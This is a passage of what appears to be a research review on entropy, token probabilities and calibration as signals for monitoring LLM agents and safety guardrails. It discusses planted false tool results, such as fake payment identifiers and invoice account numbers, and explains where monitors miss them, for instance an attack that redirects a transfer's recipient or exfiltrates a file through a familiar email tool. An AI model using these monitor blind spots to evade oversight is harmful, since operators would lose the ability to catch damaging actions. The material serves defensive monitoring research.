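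With the true result, the median action entropy was about 0.005 nats, equivalent to a choice between two actions with probabilities of 99.94% and 0.06%. Entropy was below 0.01 nats in 31 of the 53 tasks. An alarm triggered by falling entropy would be nearly useless here, because entropy was usually close to zero before anything went wrong.

The table shows what happened at the next decision. The last three columns cover only the cases where entropy after the true result was above 0.01 nats, so it had some room to fall.

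| Bad result | All cases | Cases with room to fall | Entropy fell below 0.01 | Preferred action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| False order status | 46 | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| False payment identifier | 37 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

Entropy could also rise. In two cases, a false order status raised it from below 0.01 nats to above 0.5, once by 1.20 nats. But the effect was brief, and at every later decision the median change was within about 0.001 nats of zero for all three kinds of bad result, even though the bad result was still in the agent's context.

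The agent's preferred action was more revealing. With later decisions included, a false status shifted that preference towards altering the customer's records nine times, eight of them with the same tool. After an error message, 16 of 28 changes were towards tools that read data, and 14 of those repeated the lookup that had failed. An operator could watch for such shifts by adding up the probabilities of all the tools that change records. This would require sorting the tools into those that read and those that write, which is much easier than labelling each action as safe or harmful. But the test is also cruder, because many of the shop's tasks require changing a record.

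The false payment identifier never changed the preferred action, at the next decision or later, probably because an identifier belongs in a tool's arguments and this version of action entropy covers only the tool's name. An agent about to issue a refund would call the same tool whichever payment method it chose. Similarly, the agent handling the invoice with a planted account number was always going to make a bank transfer, and the attack changes only where the money goes. Measuring entropy over tool names removes the formatting tokens from the average, but it also removes the token that determines the recipient.

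A second measure did detect many of the false identifiers. Xu and colleagues calculated the average surprise per token of the tool's result, first given only the description of the tool (S₀) and then given the whole conversation so far (S₁), and subtracted:

G = S₁ − S₀

The conversation normally makes a result easier to predict, so G was negative for all 53 true results. A false payment identifier raised G in 30 of the 31 cases where the true one had already appeared in the conversation, and in none of the six where it had not. A false order status had no consistent effect, probably because detecting it often requires reasoning about the shop's policy. G applies to what the agent reads, so it could complement action entropy, which applies to what the agent writes. However, G seems to detect only direct contradictions of something already in the context.

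These results come from one model, one simulated shop and one kind of lookup, and the false data followed simple templates. Xu and colleagues also replayed the correct action at every step instead of letting the agent carry out the actions it preferred, so nobody knows how many of the nine shifts would have ended in a damaged record. Even with true results throughout, the correct action was no longer the model's first choice in a third to a half of cases within two calls of the lookup, so the replay was by then following a path that the agent would often have left.

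Lin and colleagues point out that high action entropy may reflect harmless variety among equally good actions. For example, an agent that is equally likely to open the customer's profile or the order first has 0.69 nats of action entropy, even though either choice is fine.

### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy deals with harmless variety by grouping outputs that mean the same thing. The usual method samples several answers to one question. A second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares them in pairs, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is then calculated over the groups:

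SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the probability in group c. Suppose ten answers to a question about the capital of France consist of six that read "Paris", three that read "It's Paris" and one that reads "Lyon". Treated as three different strings, they have an entropy of 0.90 nats. Grouping the first two leaves shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. What remains is disagreement about the answer rather than its wording.

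It is harder to define when two outputs mean the same thing if they are tool calls. Lin and colleagues give three reasons. Two database queries can look quite different and return the same rows. Two identical calls can have different results if something has changed in between. And whether two clicks on a website are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do. Treating identical calls as equivalent can be a serious mistake with payments, because the second call pays the same invoice again.

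A model trained on sentences is poorly suited to grouping function calls by meaning. When Ye and colleagues used one to group calls from Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy distinguished correct calls from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.60. Grouping only calls with identical text raised the AUROC to 0.75.

Lin and colleagues note that differences between complete runs sampled from an agent reflect both the model's uncertainty and randomness in the environment. If a search engine returns different pages in two runs, for example, the runs may diverge even if the model is equally sure in both. Sampling complete runs also takes more computation with every step.

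### How the measures compare on function calls

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark that compares several of these scores on the same tool calls. It has 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In 400 of them the model must make one call to the only function available, and in the rest it must choose between functions, make several calls, or both. For each request, the model wrote one call using its most likely tokens and ten more by random sampling. The first call counted as correct if its function and arguments matched the reference. The researchers left out the 3.4% of outputs that did not form a valid call.

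The simplest successful score was the negative log-likelihood of the whole call:

U = −Σ_i log p(y_i | request, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Here y_i is the i-th token of the call. The formula adds up the surprise of each token, so an improbable token counts in full however many formatting tokens surround it. The next table gives the average AUROC over the eight models. The last column also includes calls that models made when the only available function could not do what the user wanted, all of which were wrong.

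| Score | All four tasks | With impossible requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of surprises | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Average surprise | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Highest surprise of any token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, identical text grouped | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, matching syntax trees grouped | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Sum of surprises, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 |

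The sum did slightly better than semantic entropy, with about a tenth of the compute. In a paired test across the eight models, its advantage over the syntax-tree version of semantic entropy was significant only on the two sets that included impossible requests. With only eight models, the test has little power, so the safest conclusion is that sampling ten calls brought no clear benefit.

Part of the sum's lead over the average seems to come from length. On the simplest requests the two were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.76. The gap widened when Ye and colleagues mixed requests that need one call with requests that need several. Outputs with several calls are longer and have more chances to be wrong, and only the sum grows with length. When the impossible requests made length uninformative, the average did nearly as well as the sum. An operator comparing calls of similar length may therefore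 lose little by averaging, at least for ranking.

None of the scores in the table is mean token entropy. The first three use the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and ignore how the rest of the probability is spread. When the model writes its most likely tokens, these scores usually rise and fall with entropy, but the benchmark does not test token-level entropy directly. It also tests correctness rather than harm, and it includes no attacker. A model that has accepted a planted account number could copy it while giving its tokens very high probability.

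Semantic entropy did poorly because the samples hardly varied. In one wrong call, Qwen2.5-7B added a year, 1882, to a query for the value of a Rodin sculpture, although the function accepts no such argument. All ten samples contained this mistake and differed only in punctuation, so their semantic entropy was zero. Tan and colleagues saw the same thing in trivia, where a model gave the same wrong answer every time. The sum of surprises can still detect such an error, since the model gave the mistaken token a probability somewhat below one.

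Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 improved the syntax-tree version by about 0.04 on the combined tasks, and taking 30 samples instead of 10 improved it by about 0.03. Either change makes it match or slightly outperform the sum of surprises, but the operator then pays for 10 or 30 extra calls each time.

The syntax trees themselves made a smaller difference. A syntax tree represents a call by its function and named arguments, so two calls that list the same arguments in a different order have the same tree. Grouping calls by tree improved AUROC on the combined tasks from 0.72 to 0.74. The median change across models was positive on nine of the ten sets of tasks, but statistically significant on only one. The method removes differences in notation, but it doesn't group different queries that return the same data, or separate a first payment from a repeated one.

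Ye and colleagues also tried to remove the formatting tokens from the sum. Their rule keeps only tokens that determine whether to call a function, which function to call, which arguments to include, what values to give them, and when to stop. It drops tokens that the syntax requires and the later parts of a function name once the first part has settled which function it is. The rule kept about 54% of the tokens in one model's output. It needs no labelled answers, but each output format needs its own version.

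This is the most direct test of whether formatting tokens distort the score, and leaving them out had little effect on ranking. The average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median change across models was zero, and none of the ten sets showed a significant improvement. A small effect makes sense for a sum, since formatting tokens with probabilities near one add almost nothing to it. Calibration improved more, with a smoothed version of ECE falling from 0.147 to 0.091. Multiplying many probabilities makes a long call look less likely to be right than it is, and leaving out the formatting removes some of the factors. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.97 each give a confidence of 54%, while ten give 74%. An operator who wants to defer uncertain calls to a person would find it easier to set a threshold on the score that leaves out formatting.

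### Which hosted models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the whole probability distribution at every token. Users of hosted models depend on what the provider returns, which varies by model and interface. Ye and colleagues note that token probabilities are usually unavailable for the leading models on the function-calling leaderboard.

OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists the extra data that a developer can request, including log-probabilities for the assistant's messages and for the most likely alternatives to each token. It lists no such option for tool calls, and its only option for reasoning tokens returns them in encrypted form. So even where the log-probability option works, it doesn't cover the tool call or the reasoning before it, which are the parts of an agent's output that most of the research on entropy has examined.

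The interface returns up to 20 candidates, according to the documentation of ExOpenAI, a third-party library for using it. A forum post titled *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for 20 candidates from GPT-4.1 nano. Newer models are more restricted. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* states that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on hosted models, lists log-probabilities and temperature among the settings that GPT-6 and later models do not support, so a developer also could not raise the temperature to get more varied samples.

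Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Google Cloud's documentation describes two settings, one that returns the log-probabilities of the output tokens and one that sets how many candidates to return for each token. According to LangChain, whose software connects applications to Gemini and other models, that number can be between 1 and 20. A developer reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that the settings were missing from a newer interface Google was introducing alongside the existing one.

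Twenty candidates only approximate token-level entropy, but they could be enough for action entropy. A developer could list the shop's 17 actions under single-letter labels, ask the model which it would take next, and read the probabilities of the letters. These probabilities show how the model answers a question about its next action, which may differ from what the agent would do without being asked. Jaipersaud and Creager found a close match between such answers and actions, but only for one model with two tools.

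If the provider returns no probabilities, the developer can still sample several calls and count how many match. On the function-calling benchmark, semantic entropy based on counts of matching syntax trees had an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined tasks, the same as the version that used token probabilities. However, this method requires generating ten calls for every one that runs.

### Counting actions in logs

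The cheapest fallback uses records that most agent software keeps anyway. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes calculating entropy from how often each action appears in an agent's logs:

H_A = −Σ_i p(a_i) log₂ p(a_i)

Here p(a_i) is the share of logged steps in which the agent took action a_i. The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits, and multiplying by 0.69 converts it to nats. Applying the same formula to tools gives tool entropy, and applying it to complete sequences of steps gives trajectory entropy. All three entropies can be computed from logs without access to the model.

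Action entropy calculated from a log differs from the action entropy that Xu and colleagues calculated. Theirs measures how uncertain the agent's choice was at one moment, given everything that had happened so far, whereas the log-based measure pools choices made in many different situations. One of the agents in Arigbabu's demonstration planned courses of study in five steps, each a different action, always in the same order. Its logged action entropy was 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions, although anyone who had seen one run could have predicted the next. Its trajectory entropy, which takes account of order, was zero.

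Entropy calculated from logged actions can also be lower than the model's own action entropy. If a model is split 60 to 40 between the same two actions at every step and the software always takes the more likely one, the log contains only that action and its entropy is zero. The model's action entropy is 0.67 nats at each step. The log doesn't show the alternative because it records only what the agent did.

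An operator could get closer to the model's own distribution by comparing steps taken in the same situation, such as the third step of many runs of one task. That needs far more data than Arigbabu collected. The course-planning agent ran only six times, once for each of three tasks in each of two software frameworks. Both frameworks used the same planning steps, so their entropies were bound to be identical. A larger test of 72 runs used synthetic logs. Such a test can show that the formulas respond to known patterns, but not that they are useful in practice.

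Arigbabu suggests using changes in entropy to decide which runs a person should inspect, and does not treat high or low values as good or bad. For example, tool entropy might suddenly rise on a type of task for which the agent had always used one search tool. Checking for such changes could catch an attack that makes an agent use unfamiliar tools, but would probably miss one that has the agent send a confidential file with the email tool it uses every day.

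## Whether the relation holds across models, agent software and training

Researchers have used entropy to make different comparisons, so what low entropy means depends on the comparison as well as the measure. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Researchers | What they compared | Tokens they measured | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | An agent with and without guardrail feedback | Reasoning and tool calls, token by token | None for individual steps |
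| Kim and colleagues, SafeRemind | Points in a model's thinking | Those just before each paragraph | Whether the next paragraph is harmful, safe, neutral or self-questioning |
| Shen and colleagues | Refusals and harmful answers | The whole response | Refusal or harm |
| Li and colleagues | Reasoning before and after a tool call | The two segments of reasoning | Whether a model judged the call useful |
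| Zhou and colleagues | Runs with right and wrong answers | Those after each tool reply, and the whole run | Whether the final answer was right |

Some of the findings seem to contradict each other only because the studies made different comparisons. Mou and colleagues followed entropy through an agent's output, while Shen and colleagues compared the averages of separate responses. Both findings can hold for the same model. Suppose its entropy falls steadily from 1.4 to 0.9 nats over a harmful answer and from 0.6 to 0.4 over a refusal. The harmful answer still has the higher average. Li and colleagues' result is also compatible with these, because they compared one segment of reasoning with the next. Entropy can fall within every segment, as the agent approaches its next call, and also be lower on average after a useful reply than before it.

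The two accounts still conflict over how to act on a reading. If a monitor measures an entropy of 0.4 nats just before a tool call, Mou and colleagues' account gives a reason to intervene, while Shen and colleagues' gives a reason not to. Both groups could be right about the models they tested, but then the meaning of low entropy depends on the model.

Two studies that measured entropy after a tool reply also seem to disagree. Li and colleagues found that it fell after useful calls and mostly rose after poor ones, while Zhou and colleagues found that it often fell whether the final answer was right or wrong. Part of the disagreement arises because the first study labelled calls and the second labelled final answers, and a useful search can occur in a run that ends with a wrong answer. The difference Li and colleagues found between useful and poor calls was also small, about 0.04 nats, so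 it could easily be undetectable in a comparison of whole runs.

### One model in different harnesses

Researchers can more easily judge whether the relation is general when they change only the software around a model, keeping the model, questions and measure the same. Zhou and colleagues did this with three open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6) and three harnesses (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode). They also ran each model alone, with one response per attempt and no tools. The five main benchmarks, which include competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, have answers that a program or a judge can check.

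The main entropy analysis covers Qwen and Gemma on three of these benchmarks. Entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long wrong runs had low mean entropy throughout, both in OpenCode and when the model worked alone.

In a further analysis of Gemma on the image questions in MMMU-Pro, the relation between entropy and errors varied with the agent software. When the model worked alone or in OpenCode, the wrong runs included a group of long runs with low entropy. In OpenClaw, right and wrong runs overlapped substantially. In ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones on average. A monitor that flagged long, low-entropy runs would therefore find errors in OpenCode but would be poorly suited to ZeroClaw.

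Even within OpenCode, the relation reversed in longer runs. Among runs with about four tool calls, the wrong ones had higher entropy than the right ones, but among runs with six or more calls, the wrong ones had lower entropy.

One possible reason is that a harness changes which questions the model gets wrong. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, Qwen solved 8 to 13 questions with each harness that it had missed on its own, but failed 18 to 36 that it had solved. The wrong runs in two harnesses therefore come partly from different questions, and some questions may produce more entropy than others.

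The harness also determines what text the model reads. Zhou and colleagues traced one question that Qwen answered correctly in all three harnesses. In OpenClaw, a calculation failed and the model corrected it after reading the error message. In ZeroClaw, a security rule rejected one of the model's commands, but later ones ran. In OpenCode, the command results were added to the conversation. *ProCredit* found that error messages can raise entropy, so entropy could differ between these runs even though the model, question and answer were the same.

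Repetition might also explain the long, low-entropy runs, since repeated text is easy to predict. On another benchmark, HLE-Verifiable, a language model labelled 36.8% of the wrong runs in OpenCode and 39.4% of those in ZeroClaw as containing repetitive cycles. These rates are similar, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two. But 13.0% of the wrong OpenCode runs had exhausted a budget of tokens, time or steps, compared with none in ZeroClaw. An agent that repeats itself until it reaches a limit would produce a long run with low average entropy. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

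The reversal in ZeroClaw comes from one model on one benchmark, where the agent made little use of tools. Zhou and colleagues plot the entropies but do not report how well any threshold would separate right runs from wrong ones. They also calculate entropy from only the recorded top-K probabilities, which can miss uncertainty among the other tokens. Most importantly for safety, they measure whether answers to science questions are right, and wrong answers there harm nobody. Their results show that entropy's relation to errors can reverse when the harness changes, but its relation to harm might be more or less stable.

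### How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Training can change a model's entropy far more than the choice of harness can. Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of tokens in correct solutions and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones. GRPO, which Li and colleagues used as a baseline, works this way.

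During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model's token entropy often falls sharply, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. The model's mean token entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped steeply within the first 50 training steps, and soon approached zero.

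Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, worked out which updates cause the fall. Take a token with probability π, in a distribution with entropy H, from a solution with advantage A, which is its score relative to the others in its group. To a close approximation, the update changes entropy in the direction of

−A · (log π + H)

The term in brackets is positive when the token's surprise, −log π, is smaller than the entropy, as it is for common tokens. Rewarding a common token therefore lowers entropy. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats. Raising the common one to 0.9 reduces it to 0.33, while raising the rare one to 0.3 increases it to 0.61. Penalising either token has the opposite effect.

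All four kinds of update happen at once, but the model samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding correct solutions mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely. Hao and colleagues checked this by training on only correct or only incorrect solutions. Entropy collapsed quickly with the correct solutions and stayed high with the incorrect ones.

This process doesn't depend on how certain the model should be about its current task. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on mathematics alone. Its entropy also fell on non-mathematical prompts, although by less than on mathematical ones. Training on mathematics could therefore give an agent built on such a model low entropy when it reads an email or issues a refund.

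### Whether the reward itself demands certainty

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the collapse follows from the reward. If only right final answers earn a reward of 1, the expected reward for a question is the total probability of all right solutions:

J = Σ π(y), summed over every solution y with a right answer

This sum does not reward the model for keeping several solutions available. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when the model puts all its probability on a single right solution. Ma and colleagues conclude that any optimal model does this unless training explicitly rewards entropy.

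The conclusion is too strong, because a model that divides its probability evenly between two correct solutions also has an expected reward of 1. The update process that Hao and colleagues describe pushes the model toward complete certainty by giving the most reinforcement to solutions that are already likely. Since the reward itself doesn't require that certainty, training could keep entropy high without giving up reward.

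Jin and colleagues' results show that this is possible. They trained the Qwen model with many variants of GRPO and reported each variant's entropy and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 20.4% before training.

| Training variant | Entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only from wrong solutions | 0.884 | 42.7 |
| Looser limit on raising the probability of rare tokens | 0.539 | 44.0 |
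| Bonus that keeps entropy near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 |
| Standard GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| Standard GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Learning only from right solutions | 0.015 | 42.3 |

The models in the first and last rows differ in entropy by a factor of about 60 but in accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Entropy did affect variety, since the first model solved 73.5% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts and the last solved 67.7%.

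Jin and colleagues also correlated entropy with accuracy over the course of training. The rank correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and 0.09 on a standard set of mathematics problems. Lower entropy therefore accompanied better performance on the coding benchmark and worse performance on the instruction-following test. These correlations don't show that entropy affected accuracy, because anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with entropy.

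### Entropy collapse and calibration

Low entropy after training would be less of a problem if the model had become correspondingly more reliable. To test this, Jin and colleagues added α times the mean token entropy to the training objective and varied α, using positive values to reward entropy and negative values to penalise it. They then compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong solutions.

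Before training, right solutions generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. After GRPO, both had higher probabilities and the gap between them was narrower. Miscalibration and entropy collapse were both worst with α = −0.001, followed by standard GRPO, α = 0.001 and then α = 0.002. Because the researchers varied α directly, this is better evidence of a relation than a correlation between existing models.

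Still, they judged the order from the distributions of log-probabilities and did not calculate ECE or AUROC. A narrower gap between the averages does not always mean that a score is worse at separating right solutions from wrong ones. Suppose right and wrong solutions average −0.30 and −0.50 before training, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. After training, they average −0.03 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the groups overlap less because the gap is now two standard deviations instead of one.

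Ma and colleagues provide the missing measurements for another model, Qwen3-8B. They also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so underconfidence does not affect it. The last row of the table shows their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). RLCR, an earlier method, adds a calibration penalty to the reward for right answers. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

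| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| None | Stated in words | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| GRPO | Stated in words | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated in words | 56.5 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated in words | 60.8 | 0.128 | 0.126 |

GRPO reduced ECE for both token probabilities and stated confidence, mainly because the model's accuracy rose closer to its high confidence. Ma and colleagues present the rise in PCE for token probabilities, from 0.312 to 0.362, as evidence that GRPO makes models more overconfident. However, PCE for stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363, so whether overconfidence grew depends on which source of confidence is measured.

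Several of the reported PCE values are larger than the matching ECE values. This is impossible under the published formula, in which PCE adds up only some of the gaps that ECE includes. Ma and colleagues probably averaged over only the predictions in overconfident bins. They also define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but report that it averaged 0.88 on a competition benchmark before GRPO and more than 0.98 after it. A product over a long solution would be far smaller, so these figures are probably averages per token, which are not estimates of the chance that an answer is right.

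AUROC avoids both difficulties because it depends only on ranking. After GRPO, it fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, which is barely better than guessing. The model was right more often, but its confidence was less useful for finding its wrong answers.

### Training confidence separately

DCPO has the model state a confidence after its answer and trains the two parts of the output on different rewards:

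1. For each question, the model writes eight solutions, each followed by a special marker and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The reasoning and answer are rewarded only for being right, as in GRPO.
3. The confidence c earns a reward of −|c − R|, where R mixes the share of the group's answers that were right with whether this particular answer was right.
4. Each reward changes only the probabilities of its own part of the output.

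If six of the eight answers are right and the two components of R have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Using the whole group reduces noise and removes an incentive to exaggerate. If the target were simply 1 or 0, a model that is right 75% of the time on a question would receive an average penalty of 0.25 for reporting a confidence of 1, but 0.375 for honestly reporting 0.75.

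DCPO separates the rewards because accuracy and calibration can conflict. Ma and colleagues prove that if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in right answers, a training step that improves its accuracy also worsens its calibration. The results support separating the rewards. DCPO was about as accurate as GRPO, but its ECE was roughly half of GRPO's for token probabilities and about a third of GRPO's for stated confidence. Training both parts together lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. RLCR came close to DCPO on calibration but was 4.3 points less accurate. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO reduced average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175 with the same accuracy as GRPO.

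DCPO improves the stated confidence that a model writes at the end of its response, but it does not make token-level entropy more trustworthy. It trains the reasoning tokens only for correctness, so their entropy can still collapse. Someone running a model trained this way should use the stated confidence instead of the entropy. Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on mathematics and programming, so an agent's stated confidence that a payment is safe would need a separate test.

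### What a threshold means in another model

Two models in Jin and colleagues' table have the same base model and almost the same accuracy, but one has an entropy of 0.309 nats and the other 0.018. An alarm that goes off when entropy falls below 0.1 nats would stay silent for the first and sound almost constantly for the second. Even the entropy before training is uncertain. Jin and colleagues measured about 0.37 nats in the untrained Qwen model, while Xu, Zhao and colleagues found about 0.25. The gap could come from differences in prompt format, averaging method or, if it enters the calculation, sampling temperature.

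Researchers who use entropy thresholds often set them separately for each model. In *When Should LLMs Reason?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) use entropy to decide whether a model should answer directly or reason step by step. They add up the entropies of the first 64 tokens and count the total as high if it exceeds a threshold, which they chose by search. The threshold was 10 for Qwen3-4B, 20 for Qwen3.5-35B, 32 for three older models and 39 for Qwen2.5-32B, or between 0.16 and 0.61 per token on average. This fourfold range is a good reason not to assume that a common threshold would work. One might still have worked nearly as well, since the best setting for each model need not be much better than nearby values.

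The vocabulary matters because entropy per token depends on how many tokens a text contains. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that the total entropy of a source of text is the same however a tokenizer divides it, as long as the original text can be recovered exactly. If a sentence's entropy totals 20 nats, a tokenizer that splits it into 25 tokens gives a mean of 0.8 nats per token, and one that splits it into 40 gives 0.5. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead would make the figures more comparable. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes that comparisons between tokenizers have always needed a unit taken from the text itself, but cites a warning that counting bytes only partly corrects for different vocabularies.

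Two models can assign different entropies to the same tokens. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to compute the entropy at each token of reasoning written by QwQ-32B, which uses the same family of tokenizers. Qwen3's entropy was higher for every type of token, as one would expect for text it had not written. But the two models' entropies were strongly correlated, at 0.77 to 0.84, so the ranking of tokens carried over much better than the values.

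The number of options changes the scale as well. *Reinforcement Inference*, a method that asks a model to reconsider when its entropy is high, used a threshold of 1.3 nats for questions with ten possible answers. With four answers the maximum is 1.39 nats, so the same threshold would trigger only when the model was almost guessing. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) therefore keeps the ratio to the maximum constant:

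1.3 / ln 10 = 0.565, and 0.565 × ln 4 = 0.78 nats

With this adjustment, accuracy on the four-answer questions barely changed, rising from 91.13% to 91.18%. Agents have a similar problem, because the number of available actions changes from step to step. *STAPO* (2026) gives an example from a simulated household. The agent had high entropy when it chose a sensible move from 32 possible actions, and low entropy when it had 16 options and pointlessly closed a cabinet it had already inspected. Comparing each value with the agent's usual entropy in the same situation identified closing the cabinet as the unusual step.

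### Tests that carry a threshold over

Neither Mou and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues set an entropy threshold for harm on one model and tested it on another. The closest tests from 2026 use other scores, with some encouraging results. In *EmoRouter* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from several kinds of input, thresholds set on one model and applied unchanged to others generally gave results close to those from thresholds set on the new model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that one fixed setting for a method of reducing factual errors was within 1.5 percentage points of the best setting in seven of nine model-benchmark combinations.

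*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) comes closer to agents by testing a trigger that estimates the probability that a user needs help. When a threshold chosen with four language models was applied to a fifth, F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell by an average of only 0.4 points. But the trigger produces the probability, and the models only write the suggestions that follow. Swapping the model therefore has little effect on that probability, whereas swapping an agent's model changes the distribution used to compute entropy.

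A threshold set on one dataset can fail on another, even with the same model. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one multiple-choice benchmark was so strict on another that Qwen and Gemma models answered none of the questions. Similar problems can arise across languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that gpt-6-luna, with a single confidence threshold, handled 59% of English requests automatically but only 27% of Javanese ones. The threshold needed to keep errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages.

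Good average results can also hide failures in particular models. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a predictor that estimates from the first part of a coding agent's run whether the run will succeed. Cao trained it on some agents and applied it to others, using 4,989 runs from ten models. Typical differences between pairs of new agents were small, about 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure. But the predictor's confidence was off by about 14 points when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini, and by about 11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors persisted when Cao varied the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold, but a second benchmark did not confirm them.

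A safer approach is to keep the rule for setting the threshold and recalculate the threshold for each setup. Rubenbauer and colleagues did this with SENTRY, which sets its threshold from each model's scores on harmless prompts. The operator would have to repeat the calculation after any change to the model, its training, the harness or the temperature. This method controls the rate of false alarms but not the share of attacks caught, which varied widely between models. It also assumes that high scores are the dangerous ones. An operator who moved Gemma from OpenCode to ZeroClaw would need labelled runs from the new harness to find out whether errors now came with high or low entropy.

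## Whether a guardrail's low entropy makes its verdict reliable

Low entropy is easier to test as a sign of reliability in a guardrail than in an agent, because each guardrail verdict on a labelled test set is either right or wrong. If low-entropy verdicts were reliable, an operator could act on them and send the rest to a person.

### Confidence in the verdict and entropy in the explanation

Many guardrails output their label as soon as they have read the input. Their confidence comes only from the probabilities of the label tokens, and when there are two labels, that confidence determines the verdict's entropy. Mean token entropy over a written explanation instead measures mainly how much the guardrail's wording could have varied. TS-Guard, the guardrail that Mou and colleagues built for agents, writes about 200 tokens for each tool call, so an even split between two ratings would add only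 0.0035 nats to the mean.

When a guardrail explains itself before giving its verdict, the entropy of the verdict token can also understate the guardrail's uncertainty, because the token's probability depends on the explanation. Suppose that, for a certain tool call, 60% of the analyses a guardrail might write conclude that an attacker planted the instruction, and 40% conclude that the call is harmless. After either analysis, the matching verdict has a probability of 99% and an entropy of 0.06 nats, so an operator who reads one analysis and its verdict sees 99% confidence. Over all the analyses, however, the guardrail has about a 60% chance of answering "unsafe", and the entropy of its verdict is 0.67 nats.

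### TS-Guard and ShieldAgent

Mou and colleagues measured the average token-level entropy of several guardrails on their benchmark of tool calls. Specialized guardrails had much lower entropy than general-purpose models. TS-Guard and an earlier guardrail, ShieldAgent, were the most directly comparable because both started from Qwen2.5-7B and share its vocabulary. ShieldAgent's entropy was low throughout its output, while TS-Guard's was higher during its reasoning and low mainly at the final judgment.

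The two differed greatly in accuracy. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with controversial calls counted as unsafe. ASB-Traj and AgentDojo-Traj contain prompt injections, and AgentHarm-Traj contains malicious user requests.

| Guardrail | ASB-Traj | AgentDojo-Traj | AgentHarm-Traj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no guardrail training | 63.0 | 50.5 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 56.6 | 84.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 54.4 | 58.9 | 82.6 |
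| TS-Guard | 94.8 | 86.2 | 90.2 |

ShieldAgent has low entropy but does very poorly on ASB-Traj. About 48% of the calls in that set count as unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged every call would have an F1 of 65.3. ShieldAgent scored lower than that, and lower than the untrained model it was built from.

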